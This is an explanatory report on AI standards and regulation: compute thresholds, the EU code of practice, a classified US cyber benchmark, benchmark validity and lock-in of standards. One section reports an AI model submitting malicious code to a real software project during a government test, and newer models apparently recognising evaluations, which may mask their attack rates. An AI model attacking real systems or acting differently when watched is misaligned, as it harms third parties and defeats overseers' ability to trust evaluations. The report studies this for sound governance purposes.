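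### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Providers of general-purpose models, such as the models behind ChatGPT, have had separate duties under the Act since August 2025. No harmonised standard covers these duties, and by October 2026 the Commission had not asked for one. Providers can instead sign a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission has endorsed as a practical way to comply, but the code gives no presumption of conformity.

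The safety commitments in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act identifies partly by the computing power used to train them. Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing that risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy attitude to risk.

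An assessor can check whether a company has named people to hold the four risk responsibilities and given them a budget, but not whether its model is safe as a result. Even the commitment to assign these responsibilities needed explanation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses how to interpret it, draws on practices from other safety-critical industries, and offers a detailed checklist for assigning the responsibilities.

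The code's weaker legal status makes it less likely to become fixed too early. The Commission does not have to rebut a presumption of conformity before questioning a company that follows the code, and national standards bodies do not have to vote on revisions. That suits a subject whose tests are still changing. But if the Commission requests a harmonised standard, the code is an obvious starting point, and companies that have organized their risk departments around it will have a reason to defend its wording.

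## Compute thresholds and test scores as criteria for AI, 2023 to 2026

Lawmakers had to decide which AI models to subject to extra safety requirements before anyone had a good test for dangerous ones. Most based the decision on the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, which developers can calculate. In June 2026 the US government chose a test score instead, and it has kept the test secret.

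### Thresholds in FLOP

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The model's provider must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the threshold ten times higher, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. These numbers were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The order also called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations", which would have given the government more information about a model than its training compute does. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE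 Act use the same 10^26 FLOP threshold.

Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. For an ordinary language model, the formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words and word fragments in its training text. The computer does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to process each token. Calculating how to adjust each parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

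Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure Meta reported. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) includes that figure along with several others. The two OpenAI figures are estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

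| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

Even this simple formula needs a rule about which parameters to count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so counting only the 37 billion gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold, while counting all 671 billion gives 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold. The lower figure is correct because the computer does no arithmetic with the parameters it skips.

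### What training compute misses

Compute is a rough guide to what a model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes DeepSeek-V3 as near the state of the art in August 2025, although its training compute was well below the EU threshold. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model that OpenAI had released six months earlier.

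Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch AI estimated that this requirement halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate continued, the requirement fell by a factor of about 11 (2^3.5) in the 28 months after the AI Act entered into force in August 2024. By December 2026, a developer could then match a 10^25 FLOP model from August 2024 with about 9 × 10^23 FLOP.

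On that reasoning the threshold should come down, yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a recommendation to raise it to 10^26. Which change is right depends on the threshold's aim. To catch every model that can do a particular kind of harm, it has to fall as algorithms improve, but to catch only the few most advanced models, it has to rise as developers buy more chips. The Act defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models, which favours raising the threshold, although a model that could help an attacker in 2024 does not become harmless because stronger ones appear.

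Distillation also lowers the training compute counted for a model. A developer uses a large "teacher" model to generate text and trains a smaller "student" on it. In a hypothetical case, a teacher with 400 billion parameters generates 5 trillion tokens for a student with 30 billion. Training the student takes 9 × 10^23 FLOP. Generating the text takes about 4 × 10^24 more, since each token requires two operations per parameter. The total is less than half the EU threshold, even though the teacher's training compute was far above the threshold and the student may come close to the teacher on many tasks.

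The third gap is the compute used to run the model. A model that succeeds at a task on one try in ten has a 99 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 44 independent tries (1 − 0.9^44). Repeated tries help most when a program can check each answer, as when the task is to break into a computer. If the model has 100 billion parameters and writes a million tokens per try, all 44 tries take about 9 × 10^18 FLOP, roughly a millionth of the EU training threshold.

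*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that neither the EU threshold nor the revoked American one covers the compute used to run a model after training. It suggests that a capability needing 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might need only 10^24 in a model that reasons at length or tries repeatedly. This hundredfold reduction is an illustration, not a measurement, and will vary by task.

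### The case for a crude filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls compute a proxy for capability and risk, useful because it can trigger an audit before training begins, when there is no model to test yet. The threshold also spares most of the industry, since only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and they do one or two a year. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) adds that compute is an objective quantity, so companies and regulators are less likely to disagree about it than about a model's "dangerousness".

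This is a good reason to use a threshold to select models for closer examination, but a poor reason to treat models below it as safe. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives two conditions for a training threshold to work: advanced models must need large clusters of monitored chips, and models below the threshold must not be dangerous. Better algorithms and distillation make the second condition less likely to hold. On the first, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that neither the EU nor the US set up an independent way to check the compute that developers report.

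No study links a particular number of FLOP to a particular amount of harm, so proposals for international limits depend on judgement. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, which ranges from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. The 10^24 limit comes from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, whose authors say they would rather limit training by what the finished system can do.

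The EU's compute threshold is easy to change. The European Commission can amend it through a delegated act, a kind of secondary law that needs no new vote on the AI Act, though the Act has no formula for updating the threshold. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk, and the provider of a model above the threshold can argue that its model is not a systemic risk. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, and the legislature then decides whether to make them.

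Any lock-in to the 10^25 compute threshold is more likely to be political than technical, because a company whose models fall below the threshold has a reason to oppose lowering it. Nobody has built equipment around the number, as banks did around the 56-bit key of DES.

### A secret test for "covered frontier models"

President Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), takes the other approach and sorts models by what they can do. It directs agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers may ask whether a model under development qualifies, and may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order says it does not authorize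 mandatory licensing.

In principle this is better than counting FLOP, because it would cover a small model that hacks well and exclude a huge one that hacks badly. But the order deals only with cyber capabilities, so a model that is dangerous in a biology laboratory could fall outside it. The process is also only partly voluntary. Developers can decline to give early access, but according to Breaking Defense (2026) they cannot opt out of NSA's assessment, and NSA might not tell them the result.

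The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework on time but would not publish it. The benchmark and the threshold are classified. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

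There are sensible reasons to hide the test questions. Once a benchmark is public, its answers can end up in a model's training data, and the score then partly measures memory. Publishing realistic hacking exercises could also help criminals. Kelley (2026) reported in July, in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, that NIST's new platform also grades models on exclusive data.

None of this explains why the pass mark and the method have to be secret too. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that the government could widen or narrow its review without telling the public. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, so nobody with the right expertise can catch its mistakes. It proposes using government-funded research centres such as MITRE's, whose staff already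 work with classified material, as independent assessors. That would keep the questions secret and still allow a second opinion, which outsiders had to wait about 15 years to give on the S-boxes in DES.

The government also began restricting models before the benchmark was due. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and got permission for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) says these steps amount to licensing. The Center frequently criticizes the administration, but the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* similarly complains that officials can suspend a product "under criteria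 the public has never seen".

In a separate voluntary accord with the White House, six AI companies each pledged to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies' own minimum standards for technical safety controls are due a month later, so the auditors may be hired before there are standards to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

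Developers have not supplied the missing measurements either. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's 2026 proposal for a system of regulation gave far more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors that everything else would depend on.

### What a benchmark score shows

A test score can serve as a criterion only if the test is valid, and many AI benchmarks do not clearly define what they measure. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. About half of the benchmarks tried to measure something with a vague or disputed definition, such as reasoning or harmlessness. Only 16 percent used statistical methods to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a difference in scores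 was real or due to chance.

A test's answer key may also be wrong. The research organization FutureHouse (2025) checked chemistry and biology questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of very hard questions, and found that published research contradicted about 29 percent of the official answers. The exam's makers estimated a lower rate. With an error rate near 29 percent, a pass mark of 90 percent would favour models that reproduced the mistakes.

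Models can also be inconsistent on easy questions. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but they averaged 86 percent when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and slightly altered versions of a question.

A test that asks each question once cannot distinguish a model that always fails the same 3 questions in 100 from one that fails any question at random 3 percent of the time, because both score 97 percent. If the test asks each question five times, the first model is right every time on 97 percent of the questions and the second on only about 86 percent (0.97^5). A hospital could find out what the first model gets wrong and avoid using it for that, but it could not do so with the second because that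 model's errors are random.

The exam drew its questions from ones that some model had already got wrong, so 86 percent does not estimate how models do on easy questions in general. By the rule of three, even a perfect score of 544 correct answers would show only that the failure rate on similar questions was below about one in 180.

How a standard should score repeated tries depends on the hazard. A test of medical dosing advice should use the model's worst result, because a patient needs the right answer every time, while a test of hacking should use the best, because an attacker needs to get in only once. A model that succeeds on one try in ten scores 10 percent on a single try, 65 percent if any success in ten tries counts, and practically zero if all ten must succeed. A requirement that "the model shall score below 20 percent" is therefore undefined unless the standard specifies which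 of these scores it applies to.

### When the model recognizes the test

A model may act differently when its input looks like a test, which is a problem for tests of behaviour but mostly not for tests of knowledge. In July 2026 Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute later replayed the scenario with other models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also more often described the scenario as a test, so the lower attack rate may not mean progress.

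A made-up example shows why the second finding undermines the first. An older model attacks in 5 of 100 runs and never mentions a test. A newer model attacks in 2 of 100 runs. In 60 of its 100 runs, the newer model says it is probably being tested, and it attacks in none of those 60. Both attacks therefore come from the other 40 runs, where it gives no sign of suspecting a test. Its attack rate in those 40 runs is 5 percent, the same as the older model's overall rate.

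The real models may well have improved too, but the attack rate alone cannot show whether they did, and this problem seems to be growing. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated. Testers can count how often a model mentions a test, but a model could recognize one without mentioning it.

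Car regulators faced a simpler version of this problem in 2015, when they learned that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to cut their emissions during official tests. They could respond by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. To test an AI model under equally realistic conditions, testers have to give it real targets, and in the institute's July test a real software project received the malicious code.

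### Eight months of cyber tests

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the UK institute's small, weakly defended range. On 1 December the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range in every run they completed. The institute had hardened that network and had not planted a way in. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

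Within two or three generations, models went from never beating the range to beating it every time. If a committee had started writing the small range into an ISO standard in April, it would still have been in its 38 weeks of ballots and comments when models beat the hardest range.

The December result has limits because the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Companies with alert security staff would be harder to attack. The test still has value, but each of these conditions would have to be specified in writing before two laboratories could compare their results. A range that the best models always beat can't show which of them is more dangerous. NSA presumably faces the same problem with its classified benchmark, though outsiders can't see whether the benchmark is keeping up with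 the models.

### Which measurements are ready

Committees could already standardize how to count training compute, because the arithmetic is well understood. A short document could specify which parameters to count, whether to include the compute used to generate the training data, and how to treat a model built from another one. Governments would still have to choose the threshold and revisit it often.

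The reporting of test results is also ready to be standardized, because evaluators can follow reporting rules without first agreeing on what score is safe. A standard could require them to state how many tries a model had and how the results were combined, which tools it could use and how much money it could spend, how uncertain the score is, whether people checked the marking, and how often the model mentioned being tested. NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks covers some of these items.

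Error rates are sound for narrow tasks, such as finding bleeds on brain scans, where testers know the right answers and can draw a random sample of real cases. A measured rate holds for the version of the system tested and the kind of patient sampled. It should not be treated as a score for a general-purpose model, because nobody can draw a random sample of everything people will ask it.

Tests of dangerous capabilities provide much better evidence of danger than of safety. If a model takes over a hardened network, it can do so under those conditions, even if the test has other faults. Failure is weaker evidence, because the model might succeed with a better prompt or more tries, or next month's version might succeed. Regulators should therefore not accept failure as proof of safety, but they can reasonably require stronger precautions when a model succeeds, as long as they replace the test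 when most new models pass it.

Tests of whether a model tends to behave well are not ready for a pass mark, because evaluators cannot yet tell whether a model behaves well generally or only when it detects a test. Setting a maximum rate of bad behaviour now could also do harm, since a developer could meet it by training a model that is better at detecting tests.

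## Whether to standardize early, and how to keep standards open to revision

A committee that writes an AI test into a standard now may be stuck with it after it no longer suits newer models. If the committee waits, companies may settle on a worse test of their own. The choice depends partly on how often people get stuck with a poor standard, which economists have argued about since the 1980s.

### How a worse technology can win

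Some technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, because users learn from one another or need compatible equipment. Economists call this increasing returns. The table shows what the next user gains from technology A or B, depending on how many people already use that technology. The numbers come from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989).

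| Previous users of that technology | Gain from A | Gain from B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 50 | 15 | 19 |
| 100 | 20 | 34 |

The first user would gain 10 from A or 4 from B, and picks A. Each choice of A makes it slightly better for the next user, while B still offers 4, so everyone picks A. After 100 users, the next one gains 20 from A but would have gained 34 from B if the others had chosen B. The group ends up with the worse technology even though each person chose sensibly.

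Arthur (1983) showed in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that chance can also determine which technology wins when users have different tastes. Suppose laboratories choose one after another between two test methods. Half prefer method A by 3 points and half prefer method B by 3 points. Each laboratory that already uses a method makes it worth 1 point more, because there are more results to compare with. At first every laboratory follows its own taste. Once A is four laboratories ahead, even those that prefer B choose A, and its lead keeps growing. If the laboratories choose in random order, one method gets four ahead after 16 choices on average. After that, a subsidy for the losing method has no effect if it is too small to close the gap.

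Arthur thought the most common real case was simpler. People choose a technology for good reasons, but by the time conditions change, their equipment depends on it. The 56-bit key of DES fits this description well.

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) gives the best-known example. Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 machines with the resulting QWERTY keyboard, and rivals soon sold typewriters that had no type bars to jam. But typists learned the new method of touch typing on QWERTY. Employers then bought QWERTY machines because typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, whereas typists could not easily retrain, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists already knew.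 By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the engineering reason for it was disappearing.

David believed this was the wrong keyboard. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which typists retrained on a layout by August Dvorak, and their extra speed repaid the cost of their retraining within ten days.

### The critics' reply

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this history in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). Dvorak himself had supervised the Navy study, which they considered rigged, as they recount in *Path Dependence* (1998). Several other studies found little or no advantage in his layout. Historians have not settled the matter. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found evidence supporting David and Arthur, but Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, say David's article entrenched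 two misconceptions.

Video recorders are a better case for the critics. Sony's Betamax went on sale about two years before its rival VHS reached American shops, so increasing returns should have protected it. But VHS could record for four hours, long enough for a football game, while Betamax could record for only two. Liebowitz and Margolis report in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that VHS was outselling Betamax within months.

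They also argue that somebody can usually profit from breaking a deadlock like the one in Arthur's table. If the gains from B rise steadily between the figures shown, B's 21st user gets 10 points, as much as A's first. B's owner would have to pay the first user 6 points to choose it and each of the next 19 slightly less, about 63 points in all. Later users together gain far more than that from B, and the owner can charge them for it. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but has less to gain.

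Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for lock-in experimentally in 2009 and found no market that stayed with the inferior product, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). They concluded that the danger "lies more in the minds of theorists" than in real markets.

Liebowitz and Margolis call a bad outcome a failure only if it is "remediable", meaning that somebody knew of a better option that was worth the cost of switching. The test is useful for safety standards because keeping an old rule is sometimes right. Once banks had built their systems around DES, for example, replacing it overnight might have cost more than it saved. But DES's original key length looks like a remediable error, since a longer key would have cost little, and so does NIST's decision to keep its estimate of password strength after researchers had disproved it.

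The critics' reassurance applies mainly to markets. Liebowitz and Margolis say they are "less sanguine" about law, where new rules build on old ones and nobody can profit from selling a better one. Safety standards have the same problem. Someone who invents a better test for hip implants cannot charge the patients who would avoid a second operation, and so has little money to pay manufacturers to switch.

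### What holds a safety rule in place

Laws can keep a standard in use after its publisher has withdrawn it. In 1951 the American Petroleum Institute published a specification for oil tanks with riveted shells. It withdrew the specification in 1974, but American workplace-safety rules continued to list it as one acceptable way to build a tank. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA, 2005) removed the reference 31 years later.

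Rules based on an outdated standard are harder to find when they copy its text. Officials can search for the title of a cited standard, but copied text may not mention its source. OSHA (2004) announced a project to update rules that cited outdated standards or copied their wording. It had adopted many of these rules more than 30 years earlier. The old password rules similarly survived in company policies and contracts.

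Certification gives companies a reason to defend the current test. Suppose a better test would cost 50 manufacturers €40,000 each, or €2 million in all, and save a million users €5 each in injuries and repairs, or €5 million in all. Each manufacturer still has far more at stake than any user, and may have an employee on the committee, while most users have probably never heard of the standard. Manufacturers that have already paid for a certificate may also like the old test because it keeps new competitors out.

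Liability can also keep manufacturers tied to an outdated standard. If courts treat compliance as evidence of care, a manufacturer takes a legal risk by using a better method that the standard does not yet list. Even an engineer who knows the standard is out of date may advise the company to follow it.

People who understand lock-in can also try to cause it. *Lock-In, Path Dependence, and Efficiency* (Klein, 2010) quotes a review of Douglas Puffert's history of railway gauges. According to the review, the people who chose gauges knew that early choices would reinforce themselves and tried to lock in the gauge they preferred. An AI company that offers its own test to a standards committee may have the same aim.

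### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy, described the timing problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology has become slow and expensive.

People often know more at the start than the dilemma implies. With both DES and the 2004 password guideline, the standards body knew the main weakness in advance but judged that issuing a standard mattered more. People also don't necessarily learn more as time passes. The American scheme for certifying secure computers ran for years without collecting data on the flaws its laboratories found.

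Collingridge's other premise is that change becomes harder later, but how much harder depends partly on design. Crypto agility, for example, makes it easier to replace an algorithm. Collingridge concluded that decision-makers who cannot predict the harm should prefer options they can easily correct and keep looking for signs that they were wrong.

### The case for standardizing AI early

Supporters of early standards usually start with definitions and measurement. Standardizing these early was one of the main lessons Faveri and colleagues drew from studying nanotechnology, environmental data, telecommunications and the internet. Google's charitable arm funded the work.

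In research on the internal workings of neural networks, two peer-reviewed studies reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third found that both were partly right but that nobody could compare them because their methods differed. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) use this case to argue for adopting shared guidelines now and letting researchers revise them at any time.

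Experts seem to consider early standards cost-effective but not a top priority. More than 20 specialists helped identify and rank possible projects for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Technical standards ranked seventh for cost-effectiveness and a shared vocabulary ninth, but neither was among the ten most important projects. Several authors work for a company that sells security testing and could benefit from new standards.

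The strongest argument for moving early is that companies will not wait for a committee to set standards. QWERTY became the standard without any official body choosing it. Large buyers can also establish a standard. Wasi and colleagues point out that machine-readable lists of software components spread largely because the US government required them from suppliers, and want AI labels to spread the same way.

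Insurers may also write rules before governments do. They founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo et al., 2026) recommends that the industry follow this precedent for AI. Electricity is an imperfect comparison, because its hazards changed slowly enough for insurers to learn from past claims. A faulty wire that caused a fire in 1894 would still do so a year later. The paper admits that AI changes too fast for insurers to learn this way, since the length of the tasks that agents can complete doubles about every four months.

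### The case for waiting

NIST has left specific test methods out of its planned draft on AI testing because the field is changing so fast. Including a test that models soon outgrow, like the small British cyber range, would focus effort on the wrong target.

A premature standard can also give false assurance. Lan and colleagues favour early guidelines, but they warn that a study may seem rigorous merely because it passes a checklist. They also say nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it. That condition is sensible but hard to enforce, because a busy buyer will probably use a checklist as soon as it exists.

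Early standards can also favour established companies. Wasi and colleagues acknowledge that incumbents may capture a standard, tie it to their own tools or make compliance too expensive for others. A €200,000 test would cost 0.02 percent of revenue for a company with €1 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with €2 million. Waiting does not necessarily help the small company, because it may then have to follow the largest developer's practice without any vote on it.

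Whether to adopt a standard early depends partly on how long a bad one would take to replace. Suppose a committee can adopt a test now or wait three years for research to show which test works. A working test prevents 100 injuries a year, and the committee thinks today's test has a 50 percent chance of working. Adopting it now prevents an average of 150 injuries before the research is finished (0.5 × 3 × 100). But if the test doesn't work, the committee needs *d* extra years to replace it, and 100 preventable injuries occur in each of those years. There is a 50 percent chance of this, so the delay causes an average of 50 × *d* injuries. Adopting the test now is better if *d* is less than three years.

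If *p* is the probability that today's test works, acting early is better when:

3 × *p* > *d* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* at 25 percent, the committee would have to replace a bad test within a year. DES and the password estimate each lasted about seven years after someone showed they were inadequate. With a delay that long, the committee should be more than 70 percent sure of its test before adopting it. The calculation leaves out false assurance, which would raise that threshold further. The calculation also shows why terms and reporting formats are safer to standardize early than pass marks, since a poor reporting format does less harm while people wait for a better one.

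### Ways to keep a standard open

Review dates are the most common remedy. OSHA had completed four rounds of removing outdated requirements by the time of *Standards Improvement Project-Phase IV* (2019). In *Incorporation by Reference* (2011), the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, recommended ways to update rules that cite outside standards. Reviews take up experts' time and often change nothing. The reviews of DES, for example, reaffirmed it three times.

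An expiry clause puts the burden on people who want to keep the rule. The EU, for example, approves the active ingredients of pesticides for a limited period. Its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate was due to end in December 2022, but the scientific assessment was late, so the European Commission extended the approval by a year and then renewed it for ten. The expiry date forced a decision, but only after an extension. An expiry date means little if officials always extend it, but refusing to extend may leave companies with no valid rule to follow.

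A provisional specification lets a committee try out a text before making it a full standard. In 2019 ISO published one on accidents that driver-assistance systems cause when no part has failed, such as when a camera misreads the road. Engineers used it until it became a full standard in 2022. In December 2024 ISO published another, on the safety of AI in road vehicles, which must become a full standard by the end of 2030 or lapse. But manufacturers may hesitate to buy test equipment for a text that could change, and customers may treat it as final anyway.

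In 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen described a more ambitious approach they called planned adaptation, in which a regulator revises its rules as evidence changes and also arranges the research that will supply the evidence. They surveyed American health, safety and environmental regulation and found few programmes that did both, including those for aviation safety and air pollution.

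American law requires a review of the main air pollution limits every five years, with advice from independent scientists. When the Environmental Protection Agency set its first limit for fine particles in 1997, many scientists thought the evidence was incomplete, and Congress paid for a large research programme. The agency later lowered the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and to 9 in 2024. This is good evidence that a regulator can act early and still learn. But the process is expensive, the reviews have usually run late, and companies and campaigners often challenge the results in court. The FDA's change control plans for AI devices are similar and cheaper, but they only let a manufacturer change its product and do not improve the FDA's test.

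Planned adaptation needs data on harm, which a duty to report incidents can provide. Trout and colleagues propose compulsory disclosure of severe AI incidents and a NIST database for voluntary, anonymous reports, modelled on NASA's for aviation. They cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled malpractice claims and used them to produce advice for doctors that helped sharply reduce deaths. The lead author's company sells AI insurance and would benefit from shared data, but Gekker's experts also ranked incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

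Companies may hide incidents for fear of lawsuits, so a reporting duty needs some legal protection and somebody to check compliance. The reports also have to include how much people use the system. A chatbot with 80 incidents in 4 million conversations has a lower incident rate than one with 50 in 1 million, despite its higher total.

Another remedy is to put the requirement and the test method in separate documents. OSHA's tank rule required tanks "built in accordance with acceptable good standards of design" and named the 1951 specification as one way to comply. OSHA could therefore delete the specification and keep the requirement. The general wording left manufacturers less certain how to build a safe tank.

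A new test can also change how strict a requirement is. The EU kept its limit of 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre for new diesel cars when it made road tests binding in 2017. But cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory, so the EU at first allowed them 2.1 times the limit in the road test. Committees that replace an AI test will face similar pressure to lower the pass mark.

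### A robustness clause, written two ways

Suppose a committee is writing a standard for driverless forklifts that use a camera to avoid people. It could require a fixed score: "The system shall detect at least 95 percent of the people in Test Set 1." The test set has 2,000 published images of one person each, 1,800 in clear air and 200 in dust. One forklift misses 20 people in clear air and 40 in dust. It passes with 97 percent, although it misses one person in five in dust. A rival manufacturer could train its system on the published images and score 99 percent without making its forklifts any safer.

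The committee could write the same clause in a form that is easier to revise.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The forklift shall detect people in its path in time to stop, in every condition its instructions allow. |
| Current test, in a separate annex | In each condition, the forklift shall detect at least 294 people in 300 unpublished scenes. |
| Reporting | Operators shall report how often the forklift meets people, and how often it misses one, in each condition. |
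| Review | The committee shall review the test within six months if forklifts miss more than 4 percent of people in any condition. |
| Expiry | The annex lapses after two years unless the committee publishes evidence for keeping it. Manufacturers must then justify a test of their own. |

The first forklift would now fail, unless its manufacturer forbade its use in dust. A redesigned model detects 295 of 300 people in dust and passes, though with so few scenes its true miss rate could still be nearly 4 percent. Workers wear radio tags, so the forklift can record people whom the camera missed. In the following year, operators report 10,000 encounters in dust and 600 misses, or 6 percent. The committee finds that dust in real warehouses is thicker than in the test, so it adds harder scenes to the annex and leaves the requirement unchanged.

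This version costs more to run. If 40 models have to take the new test at €20,000 each, manufacturers pay €800,000. Somebody has to keep the scenes secret, and laboratories have to run some forklifts on both versions to find out how the scores compare. The figures of 294 and 4 percent are still judgements, and the committee may have to correct them when it sees more accident data.

The revisable version also needs a law that accommodates revisions. A US federal rule that cites a standard covers only the edition that the Office of the Federal Register approved. If the rule cited the first annex, forklifts would still only have to pass the easier dust test, even after the annex was revised, until the agency changed the rule. Lawmakers could instead put the requirement in the law and name the annex as one way to meet it, but an inspector would then have to judge whether any other method a manufacturer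 chose met the requirement.
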